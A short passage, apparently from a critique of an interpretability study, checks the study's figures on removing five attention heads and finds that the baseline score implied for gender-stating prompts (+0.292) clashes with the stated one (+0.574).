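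The study's comparison between types of prompt also needs checking. It reports that removing the same five heads slightly improves the score on prompts that state a person's gender, such as "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The score after removal is +0.359, so the reported improvement of 0.067 implies a starting score of +0.292. Elsewhere, however, the study gives the starting score as +0.574. If that figure is right, the removal did more damage on these prompts than on the original ones.
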